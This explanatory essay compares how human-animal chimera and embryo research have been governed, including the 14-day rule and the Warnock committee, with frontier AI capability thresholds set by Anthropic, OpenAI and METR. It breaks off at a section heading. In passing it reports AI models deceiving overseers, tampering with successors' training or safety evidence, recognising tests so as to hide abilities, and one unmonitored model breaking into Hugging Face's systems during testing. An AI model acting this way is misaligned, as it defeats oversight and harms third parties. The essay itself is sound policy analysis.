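# What the governance of human-animal chimera research can teach about capability thresholds for frontier AI

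## What is a human-animal chimera, and what is an AI capability threshold?

A human-animal chimera is an animal, or an animal embryo, that contains living human cells alongside its own. Biologists make chimeras to study how human tissue grows and goes wrong, and some hope to grow human organs in pigs. The work makes many people uneasy. Since the 1980s, scientists, funders and governments have restricted it, along with research on human embryos and stem cells. They have limited how long embryos can be grown in the laboratory, sorted experiments into allowed, reviewed and barred, and used specialist committees to approve and monitor the sensitive ones.

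The limits on artificial intelligence are newer and less settled than those on chimera research. Several companies have promised to add safeguards, or to stop, if their models reach certain dangerous abilities. A capability threshold is the stated level of ability at which that should happen. Whether the tools for governing chimera research could be useful for AI depends on the details of both fields. On the biological side, those details begin with the first two weeks of an embryo's life.

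### The first two weeks of a human embryo

Development begins when a sperm fertilises an egg, forming a single cell called the zygote. The zygote soon starts to divide, and each of the first divisions takes 18 to 24 hours, according to the *Glossary* (2025) of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR). By day four the embryo is a compact cluster of about 16 cells. By day five or six it is a blastocyst, a hollow ball filled with fluid. Its outer layer will attach to the wall of the uterus, and a small clump of cells inside it, the inner cell mass, will form the embryo proper.

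The cells in that inner clump are pluripotent, meaning they can develop into any tissue of the body, such as bone, liver or nerve, and even into sperm or eggs. Researchers can remove them and keep them dividing in a dish as embryonic stem cells. They can also reprogram ordinary adult cells to become pluripotent, without using an embryo. Pluripotency accounts for most of the promise of chimera research and most of the worry about it, because cells that can form any tissue may also end up anywhere in the chimera's body.

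Once the embryo has implanted in the uterus, the inner cell mass flattens into a disc. At about 14 days, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears on the disc and marks the future rear end of the body. After that the embryo can no longer split into twins, because its cells have begun to commit irreversibly to specialised tissues and organs. Regulators in many countries have set the limit for growing human embryos in the laboratory at 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first.

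### How human cells get into an animal

In the classic method, a researcher injects human pluripotent stem cells into an animal's blastocyst and transfers the embryo to a surrogate mother's uterus. If the human cells survive, they divide and specialise along with the host's cells.

Human cells mostly do badly in animal embryos. In *Human-Mouse Chimerism for Organogenesis Without Neural or Germline Contributions* (2026), Ye, Kadier and colleagues at the University of Macau injected human embryonic stem cells into mouse blastocysts and examined the fetuses two weeks into the pregnancy. They had given the cells an extra gene that protects against cell death and can be switched on with a drug. They found no human cells in any fetus when the gene was off. When it was on, about half the fetuses contained human cells, which made up between 2 and 9 of every 10,000 cells in those fetuses.

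In the same experiment, the team tested a way to keep human cells out of the places that trouble people most. They deleted two genes from the stem cells, one that the precursors of sperm and eggs need and one that nerve cells need. The edited cells still contributed to bone and liver, but the team found no human germ cells in the gonads and no human nerve cells in the brain or spinal cord. Unedited cells reached both places at similarly low numbers, so the edited cells' absence is unlikely to be due only to the rarity of human cells. Ye and colleagues describe the resulting animals as free of ethical concerns, but this is an overstatement because the edit does nothing for the welfare of the mice.

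Researchers do such experiments partly for basic science. Putting a stem cell into an embryo is a direct way to find out what the cell can become, and researchers learn about the barriers between species from the failures. The most ambitious practical aim is to grow organs for transplant. The technique is called blastocyst complementation, which Nottle, Cowan and Hawthorne (2026) illustrate with the pancreas in *Blastocyst Complementation*. Researchers first disable a gene that the pig embryo needs to make a pancreas. Then they inject human stem cells, which should form a human pancreas instead.

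This works between rodents. Researchers have grown rat pancreases in mice, and according to the public information site A Closer Look at Stem Cells, mouse stem cells formed an entire pancreas in rats that could not grow their own, and cells from those organs reversed diabetes in mice. Work with human cells in pigs is much less advanced. Nottle and colleagues name the poor incorporation of human cells as the main scientific hurdle, and so far researchers have shown incorporation only early in pregnancy. *Immunometabolism of Liver Xenotransplantation and Prospective Solutions*, a review article, cites the best figures, from pig fetuses at 28 days in which 40–60% of the cells in the targeted organs were human. The tiny numbers from Macau are consistent with this because they measure the share of human cells in tissue from across the fetus rather than in a particular organ.

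Making room for human cells in one organ does not keep them out of others. In *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025), the ISSCR therefore asks researchers to proceed in steps, stopping at fixed points to check how far the human cells have spread before letting a pregnancy run to term.

Chimeras also serve as models of human disease. To make these, researchers usually put human cells or tissue into an animal after birth. Living human brain tissue is the obvious candidate, because nobody may experiment freely on a person's brain. On 16 September 2026, a team led from Stanford University published the most extensive example so far in *Nature*. *Scientists Grew More Human Brain Tissue in a Mouse Than Ever Before* (Cara, 2026) reported the work for general readers. The team bred mice that lack most of their cortex, the outer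 layer of the brain that handles sensation, movement and decisions. A few days after the mice were born, the team implanted organoids, small three-dimensional clusters of human brain tissue grown from stem cells.

Three months later, human grafts made up 91.9% of the cortex by volume in the seven animals that the team measured, according to *Xenocortical mice* (Farahany and Seth, 2026). The animals did better than chance in a maze that requires memory, while mice without a cortex did not. When the team deprived them of oxygen, they developed a faulty gait, but other mice under the same conditions did not, so the method might yield a model of cerebral palsy. It is less clear whether it will tell doctors much about human illness. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan told Cara that he found the claims a little too optimistic, since a mouse with human cells in its brain is still quite different from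 a person.

The Stanford mice also cast doubt on an assumption behind many of the rules. *What's Wrong with Human/Nonhuman Chimera Research?*, a 2016 article, gives the usual reasoning that human cells transferred after birth are unlikely to integrate much into the animal's body, while cells transferred into the embryo may spread widely, perhaps into the brain. On that view, the timing of the transfer is a reasonable, easily checked proxy for what people care about. But the Stanford mice received the cells after birth, and the cells formed nearly the whole cortex, which weakens the proxy. Farahany and Seth conclude that timing may matter less than people thought, though they stress that nothing in the mice so far points to human-like abilities and that the animals may well have no experience of any kind.

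### Hybrids and embryo models

A hybrid comes from the egg of one species and the sperm of another, as a mule comes from a horse and a donkey, so every one of its cells carries genes from both parents. A chimera's body is instead a mixture of cells, each of which comes entirely from one source or the other.

Legislators do not always use the terms this way. Louisiana makes it a crime to create a "human-animal hybrid", which the statute defines to include a nonhuman animal whose brain is wholly or mostly human neural tissue. A biologist would call that animal a chimera. Arizona has a nearly identical law. Both laws exempt human tissue that researchers transplant after birth, so they do not cover the Stanford mice. The exemption rests on an assumption about timing that those mice put in doubt.

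Researchers make an embryo model by coaxing stem cells to assemble themselves into a structure that imitates some stage of a human embryo, with no animal or fertilisation involved. A team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel took such structures to a stage resembling day 14, and acknowledged in *Complete human day 14 post-implantation embryo models from naive ES cells* that they lacked some features of a real embryo of that age. It is hard to say how closely a model must resemble an embryo before it deserves the same caution. Lewis and Holm (2026) argue in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines* that even the revised professional rules do not clearly separate embryo models from simpler structures that copy a single stage or body part.

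### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how such a model is made. Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data. In the next stage, pretraining, they run the data through a neural network, a large web of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. These strengths, called the model's weights, are numbers stored in a file, and anyone with a copy of that file has the model. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge but little refinement.

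Developers prepare the base model for use with further training, called post-training. They train it on chosen examples of good work and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. After that, they add other software, such as a chat window, filters for harmful content, web access, and tools that let the model carry out long tasks by itself.

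A company can then use the model internally before, or instead of, offering it to others. It can sell access over the internet while keeping the weights private, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Publishing the weights is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. Updates and further training usually follow deployment.

The stages overlap, and a model's abilities keep growing through most of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came mostly from larger pretraining runs, but recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer during use. A developer who tests a model only at the end of pretraining may therefore miss much of what it will later be able to do. Outsiders are in an even worse position because they learn very little about systems that companies use only in-house.

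### If the model can do X, then do Y

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. It becomes part of a safety rule when someone decides in advance what will follow from the result. *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if they are not ready.

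The primer's worked example is a model that could advise a malicious person so well that the person had a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. That ability is the tripwire. A developer whose model has it may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice, and must store the weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer who cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it. People who disagree about how soon such a model will exist can still agree on what should happen if one does, which is part of the appeal of this approach. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage such risks.

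It is hard to know whether X is true. Testers cannot run the ideal experiment, which would give novices the model and some basic equipment, tell them to build the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. They could instead set laboratory tasks that are about as difficult but use a harmless microbe, which is slow and expensive. Or they could have a human expert stand in for the model, note where novices need the most help, and turn those moments into quick automated questions. The most common method in 2024, when the Carnegie Endowment published the primer, was to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology that are easier than the real task. A model that fails such a test is probably far from the tripwire, but passing shows little, so testers then need the slower and more expensive methods.

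Tests can understate or overstate a model's abilities. A model may do poorly because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, or do well because it had memorised similar questions from its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could hide a dangerous ability until after release. The usual remedy is to leave a buffer, so that safeguards take effect when tests suggest a model is near the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

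### When a rule can move from one field to the other

Chimera rules and AI capability thresholds have different aims. In *Beyond human dignity concerns*, Ishii (2026) compared chimera policy in the United States, Japan and China and found that all three generally require measures against chimeras that might acquire human-like dignity or impair human dignity, but differ widely in their concern for the animals. *Balancing flexibility and ethical oversight* traces Japan's embryo rules to a 2004 government report that called the embryo the "germ of human life" and held that society owes it special respect. AI capability thresholds aim to prevent severe harm to people at large.

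A mechanism can serve a new aim only where the facts it relies on are present. For each mechanism used in biology, we need to ask what it controls, which facts make it work, and whether AI development shares those facts. A speed limit, for example, works on roads because every car has a speedometer and the police can measure the same speed from the roadside. A ski resort could put up the same signs, but skiers have no speedometer, so most of them could not tell whether they were obeying.

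## How do AI capability thresholds work today?

Anthropic published its first framework with capability thresholds in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that such policies commonly set conditions for halting development, a schedule of tests and a procedure for revising the policy. Each company writes its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them.

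Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. They cover areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and the company's own review bodies decide what to do when a model reaches one. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each concluded that they had reached one of their own most serious thresholds.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

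Two of the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred.

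Another threshold concerns sabotage by AI systems themselves, and it depends on how people use the systems as well as what they can do. It applies once an organisation relies heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and can act independently and deceive well enough to make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to happen first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety.

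The last threshold is the automation of research in fields where sudden progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. AI research is easier to assess than the other fields, and speeding it up could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

Since February 2026, Anthropic has attached two sets of measures to each threshold. The first is what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second is what it thinks the whole industry should do, but does not promise to do alone. Before then, it had committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did.

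At the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic's own plans differ little from what it recommends to everyone. It already uses access controls, protections against theft of the model weights, and classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. It expects these measures to meet the recommended standard. At the higher weapons threshold, its plans and recommendations differ widely. Anthropic recommends protection that would hold even against well-resourced groups, which would probably require security at about level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of request, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

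The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises is also wide for automated research. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody could use the developer's models to cause a catastrophe, including spies backed by a leading state and the company's own chief executive. It promises less for itself, namely ambitious research on security, central logs of all critical AI development, regular tests of its models' behaviour, and Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews. Anthropic commits to delaying development for safety only if it is clearly ahead of all competitors, or if every competitor at the same level has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

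The requirement for a "strong argument" is looser than the one it replaced. Earlier versions of the policy listed specific controls for each of several AI Safety Levels, but Anthropic came to think that such lists were too rigid for models that did not exist yet. Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of the change, that developers may disagree about what a good argument looks like.

Staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the decision rests largely on the argument that other developers' models pose the danger anyway.

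### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached one of its thresholds, the evidence would persuade governments and other developers to act. This mostly did not happen, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced the February rewrite. Models came close to the thresholds, but the company often could not tell whether they had passed them.

Biology is its main example of this "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models know enough biology to pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either, so Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

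The delay weakens reassuring results more than worrying ones. If a trial showed that an old model gave novices serious help, the result would still matter, because a newer model is probably at least as capable. But a company can learn very little from a reassuring trial of an old model about the one it is about to release, even though reassuring evidence is what it most needs to go ahead with confidence.

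Anthropic has responded by adding the safeguards whenever it is unsure. In May 2025 it activated the stricter protections for its weapons threshold, which it found feasible at reasonable cost. This is a sensible way to run a company under uncertainty, but it does little to convince anyone else, because Anthropic can tell a government only that the model might be dangerous. Anthropic admits that its own uncertainty is a weak argument for asking others to act.

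The usual remedy, a buffer, has not solved the problem. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale, but the company dropped that figure in October 2024, saying that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It also disclosed that its tests in one area had never been designed to establish that buffer.

The same problem now affects the AI research threshold, even though that threshold doesn't involve slow laboratory work. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

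### What counts as twice as fast

Anthropic now treats the AI research threshold as met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress accelerates dramatically because AI is doing the research. For the second case, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

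Doubling the rate of AI progress means making two years of progress in one. Because progress compounds, this squares the yearly gain rather than doubling it. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before, and that better algorithms let each unit of computing power do three times as much. The developer's effective computing power then grows 3 × 3 = 9 times in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 times in two. A developer that fits both years into one therefore makes an 81-fold gain in that year. In general, if effective computing power normally grows by a factor of *g* each year and progress speeds up *r* times, the yearly gain is *g* to the power *r*.

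Anthropic distinguishes doubling the rate at which its models improve from doubling the productivity of its researchers. A team that writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same chips to finish the same experiments, so its models won't necessarily improve twice as fast.

Anthropic has had to clarify the definition twice since February. In April it explained that it meant the pace of progress, not the productivity of staff. In July it considered a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace stays the same. It decided that this would not cross the threshold. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", whereas a 14-day limit needs no such clarification, at least for an ordinary embryo.

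### METR's measurement and Anthropic's announcement

In the autumn of 2026, staff from METR, an outside organisation, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to measure the acceleration. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that the company's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025.

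That conclusion rests on METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR derived the estimate from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Because gains compound, the interval leaves more uncertainty than it appears to. If a normal year brings a 9-fold gain, as in the policy's example, a 1.5-fold speed-up would mean a 27-fold gain in a year, and a 2.8-fold speed-up would mean a gain of about 470-fold. This is only an illustration, because METR measured test scores and not effective computing power.

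Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR is more confident that growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that is right, the automation condition is easily met, but it remains unclear whether the speed-up reaches two.

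Readers outside Anthropic cannot check this for themselves. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would be useful to a competitor, but it also means the public is likely to see less of the evidence for this threshold as that evidence improves.

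An earlier disagreement shows how much can depend on wording. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. It put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

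On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The words "or expect" in the policy allow this. A company that waits for proof of runaway progress may find out too late, and acting on a forecast restores some of the buffer that Anthropic had given up. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to dispute than a measurement, and Anthropic might reasonably have made the same announcement in August or the following spring.

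Under the policy, the announcement does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its main formal effect is to require external review of some Risk Reports, which until then had been only a goal. Anthropic must have at least one external reviewer examine any report that covers a model over this threshold and leaves out information that matters for judging the risk.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. This version was in force when the company assessed its Astra model in August 2026, and it defines the levels roughly as follows.

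| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
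| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model at the High level in biology or cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

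Anthropic's threshold for AI research applies at double the normal rate of progress, while OpenAI's Critical level applies at about five times the 2024 rate, or sooner if a superhuman research agent arrives first. A developer moving at the pace METR estimated would be at or near Anthropic's threshold and less than halfway to OpenAI's. OpenAI also promises a halt at its threshold, while Anthropic does not. Each company chose a point on a continuous scale, with no technical reason requiring that number, and attached consequences it thought it could accept.

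OpenAI begins with automated tests and decides in advance what score would suggest a model has reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, weighs the results along with other evidence and can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory work or an assessment by outside experts. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team, the staff behind this process, in July 2026, but the company says the team remains.

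### The first model at OpenAI's Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites internal tests from the preceding days and expert opinion. Less than four weeks later, the company concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, making it the first model it had placed at that level.

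The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is much more direct than anything Anthropic could offer in biology. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of writing attacks on known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better than OpenAI's previous model, and during the test it found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, one of which ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file.

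Testers can do this because a cyberattack on their own isolated computer is real but hurts nobody. They can let the model attempt the attack they fear and see within days whether it succeeds. No one can do the same with a biological weapon. The zone of ambiguity therefore seems to depend heavily on the type of danger, and where testers can safely try the real task, a threshold can work much like a measurement. Some judgement remains even for cyberattacks, because the definition refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI's experts tested a few.

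OpenAI stopped the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. When it declared the threshold crossed on 1 September, it also declared the safeguards sufficient for release, so the complete halt described in its framework never took effect. In tests with prompts designed to get around the model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Filters and monitoring outside the model have to catch the rest, about one in twelve. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and has since released Astra to the public.

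The Astra episode was one reason OpenAI called for an approach that goes beyond its existing framework, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August. Another was that a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test that summer. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the explanation of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities.

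This is a serious weakness in any system of thresholds. If safeguards depend on the company's estimate of a model's ability, the models the company underestimates get the weakest safeguards. The harm in this case also came during testing, when a developer is supposed to be finding out how capable the model is.

OpenAI has since come to rely somewhat less on thresholds and more on safeguards during training. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools for models above a certain general level of capability, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe enough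 for a stated use, though OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out different protections for research, internal use and public release.

### What the law requires

Governments have begun to make such frameworks compulsory. Anthropic notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act all call on frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The two state laws also require developers to report serious safety incidents. The European code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act.

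OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) describes it as the public account of how the company's practices fit the law, and the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation. The new framework covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could therefore be well below OpenAI's own thresholds and still pose a risk that the law requires the company to address.

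The European rules also cover changes to models after release. According to Blockport, OpenAI commits under these rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating, and to revise a report if further training or new connections to other software increase the risk.

None of the three sets a ceiling on capability. SB 53 requires large developers to explain which thresholds they use, but lets them choose those thresholds. The European code comes closest, because companies that sign it promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. However, they write the criteria for that judgement themselves. A company that breaks its published promises may get into legal trouble that it might have avoided by promising less.

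Shared limits on AI capabilities exist only as a proposal. In late 2026, OpenAI called for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. It suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to tell when a model has reached a limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company did not specify where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

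## Why did the 14-day rule last, and what happened when science reached it?

Embryo researchers have worked under the 14-day limit for about four decades. When it was introduced, no laboratory could keep an embryo alive for even half that long. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive almost to the limit and then stopped, and people have argued since then about whether to extend it.

### From Washington to Westminster

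The 14-day rule began in the United States, though most people associate it with Britain. In 1978 a British woman gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The next year an ethics board at the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare recommended allowing research on human embryos up to the 14th day of development. The board had held eleven hearings in nine cities and reviewed more than two thousand documents from the public, according to Matthews, Iltis and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*. The recommendation never became law, but American scientists still use it as a guide.

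The British government announced its own inquiry in July 1982, led by the philosopher Mary Warnock. *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews and Gallego Marquez, 2019) describes a committee of nine men and seven women. Seven members were doctors or scientists from different religious backgrounds, none of whom worked directly on IVF. The rest included solicitors, social workers and a theologian. The committee took evidence from about 300 organisations and specialists, and received another 695 submissions from the public. One member, the developmental biologist Anne McLaren, spent the second meeting teaching the others how an embryo grows, so that they would understand their options for where to draw a line.

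Warnock asked how people ought to treat embryos and what protection the law should give them. She did not try to settle when a human life begins, because she doubted that philosophy could give a definite answer, and a committee that waited for one might never have finished its report. She also saw no point in recommending anything that Parliament would never pass or that nobody could enforce.

The committee's members all agreed that human embryos should have some legal protection, but they agreed on little else. Three opposed all experiments on embryos because they thought it wrong to create something that could become a person and then deliberately destroy it. Another four accepted research on embryos left over from IVF but opposed creating embryos for research, which the committee supported by only nine to seven. Warnock later said that a united committee would have been unrepresentative,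 because the public was divided too.

The committee reported in July 1984. Only nine of its 64 recommendations concerned embryo research. The committee wanted to require a licence for every project and to ban transferring an embryo to a woman after it had been used in research. It also wanted to make it a crime to keep an embryo past 14 days or to place a human embryo in the uterus of another species.

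Parliament took another six years to pass a law, and for part of that time a complete ban on embryo research seemed possible. In 1985 the MP Enoch Powell put forward a bill that would have made all such research a crime, including research to improve IVF. The bill failed. The Conservative prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, favoured a law based on Warnock's proposals, although they were liberal about research. Meanwhile the Medical Research Council, which distributes government money for biomedical research, set up a voluntary licensing body that applied the 14-day limit.

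Scientists kept to the voluntary limit, and Matthews and Gallego Marquez report that several scholars think this helped bring about the eventual law. That is plausible, since their compliance gave Parliament a working system to vote for. But complying was easy, because no scientist at the time could have grown an embryo for 14 days anyway.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law on 1 November 1990. It made the 14-day limit binding and created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses and monitors IVF and embryo research. A 2008 amendment let researchers with a licence make human-animal hybrid embryos in exceptional circumstances. The 14-day limit also applies to these embryos, because the Act covers what the HFEA calls "human or admixed embryos".

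### Why fourteen days

McLaren supplied many of the arguments for the 14-day limit. The primitive streak appears at about that time and is easy for researchers to see. It forms before nerve cells do, so an embryo that has not reached this stage cannot feel pain. An embryo also loses the ability to split into twins at about the same time, which McLaren thought of as the beginning of an individual. She said that if she had to choose a stage and say "This is where I began being me", she would choose this one.

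The argument from twins is that an embryo that might still become two people can hardly be one particular person already, so a researcher who destroys it has not destroyed an individual. Opponents of embryo research reply that the embryo is an early human life whether or not it later divides, and that destroying it is wrong for that reason.

Of McLaren's two main reasons, the argument from individuality supports a limit of about 14 days, but the argument from pain would allow a somewhat later one. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists proposed 17 days to the committee because the nervous system starts to develop then, while the British Medical Association preferred 14. A 14-day limit therefore includes a small safety margin if what matters is pain, but none if it is individuality.

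Warnock partly accepted the charge that the number was arbitrary, writing in 2017 that the committee had not picked it at random but might have chosen a slightly different one. She cared more that the limit be definite. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her practical reason, that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". An inspector can check a laboratory's records without taking a view on what an embryo is.

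As well as counting days, researchers can check for the primitive streak. They can do this repeatedly without disturbing the embryo, so they are unlikely to pass the limit by accident. Matthews and colleagues note that some countries' laws set the limit by the number of days, some by the streak and some by both.

None of this satisfied the critics. Britain's Chief Rabbi, Immanuel Jakobovits, called the rule a compromise set at a random point. The philosopher Richard Hare complained that the committee had not worked through the benefits and harms of the different moral positions. Hare had a point, since the committee did more to report what most of its members felt than to argue for it. Jakobovits's complaint seems weaker. Growth is continuous, so any limit on it is partly arbitrary, as is a voting age of 18. But that reply only works for people who think there should be a line after fertilisation.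 Someone who thinks an embryo deserves full protection from the first day would reject the 14-day limit however well it fits the biology.

### A limit that nobody could reach

Admirers of the 14-day rule usually say it has lasted because it is clear and because of how it was developed. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body that advises on ethics in biology and medicine, attributes the success of the 1990 Act to the ethical foundations that Warnock laid. Matthews and colleagues suggest that the rule may owe much to the open and thorough deliberation behind it in the United States and Britain.

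But Matthews and colleagues also offer a less flattering explanation. When the committees proposed the limit, nobody could grow a human embryo for more than five or six days, so scientists gave up nothing by promising to stop at 14, while opponents who wanted no embryo research at all made a large concession. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics observed in 2017 that for more than 25 years there had been no scientific prospect of sustaining an embryo past the limit, so the compromise remained one-sided throughout that time.

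Scientists had no opportunity to break the rule before 2016, so three decades of perfect compliance are very little evidence of what they would do once it prevented an experiment.

Scientists accepted the limit because they gave up little by doing so, but that does not explain why Parliament chose it over a total ban, or why Canada, South Korea and Sweden wrote it into their own laws. For that we probably need the first explanation, that the line was clear enough for politicians to explain to voters and the committee behind it had visibly listened to people who disagreed. The clear line did not win over Austria, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey, which ban embryo research altogether. Some scholars think Italy did so partly in reaction to Britain's permissive approach.

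### The embryos of 2016

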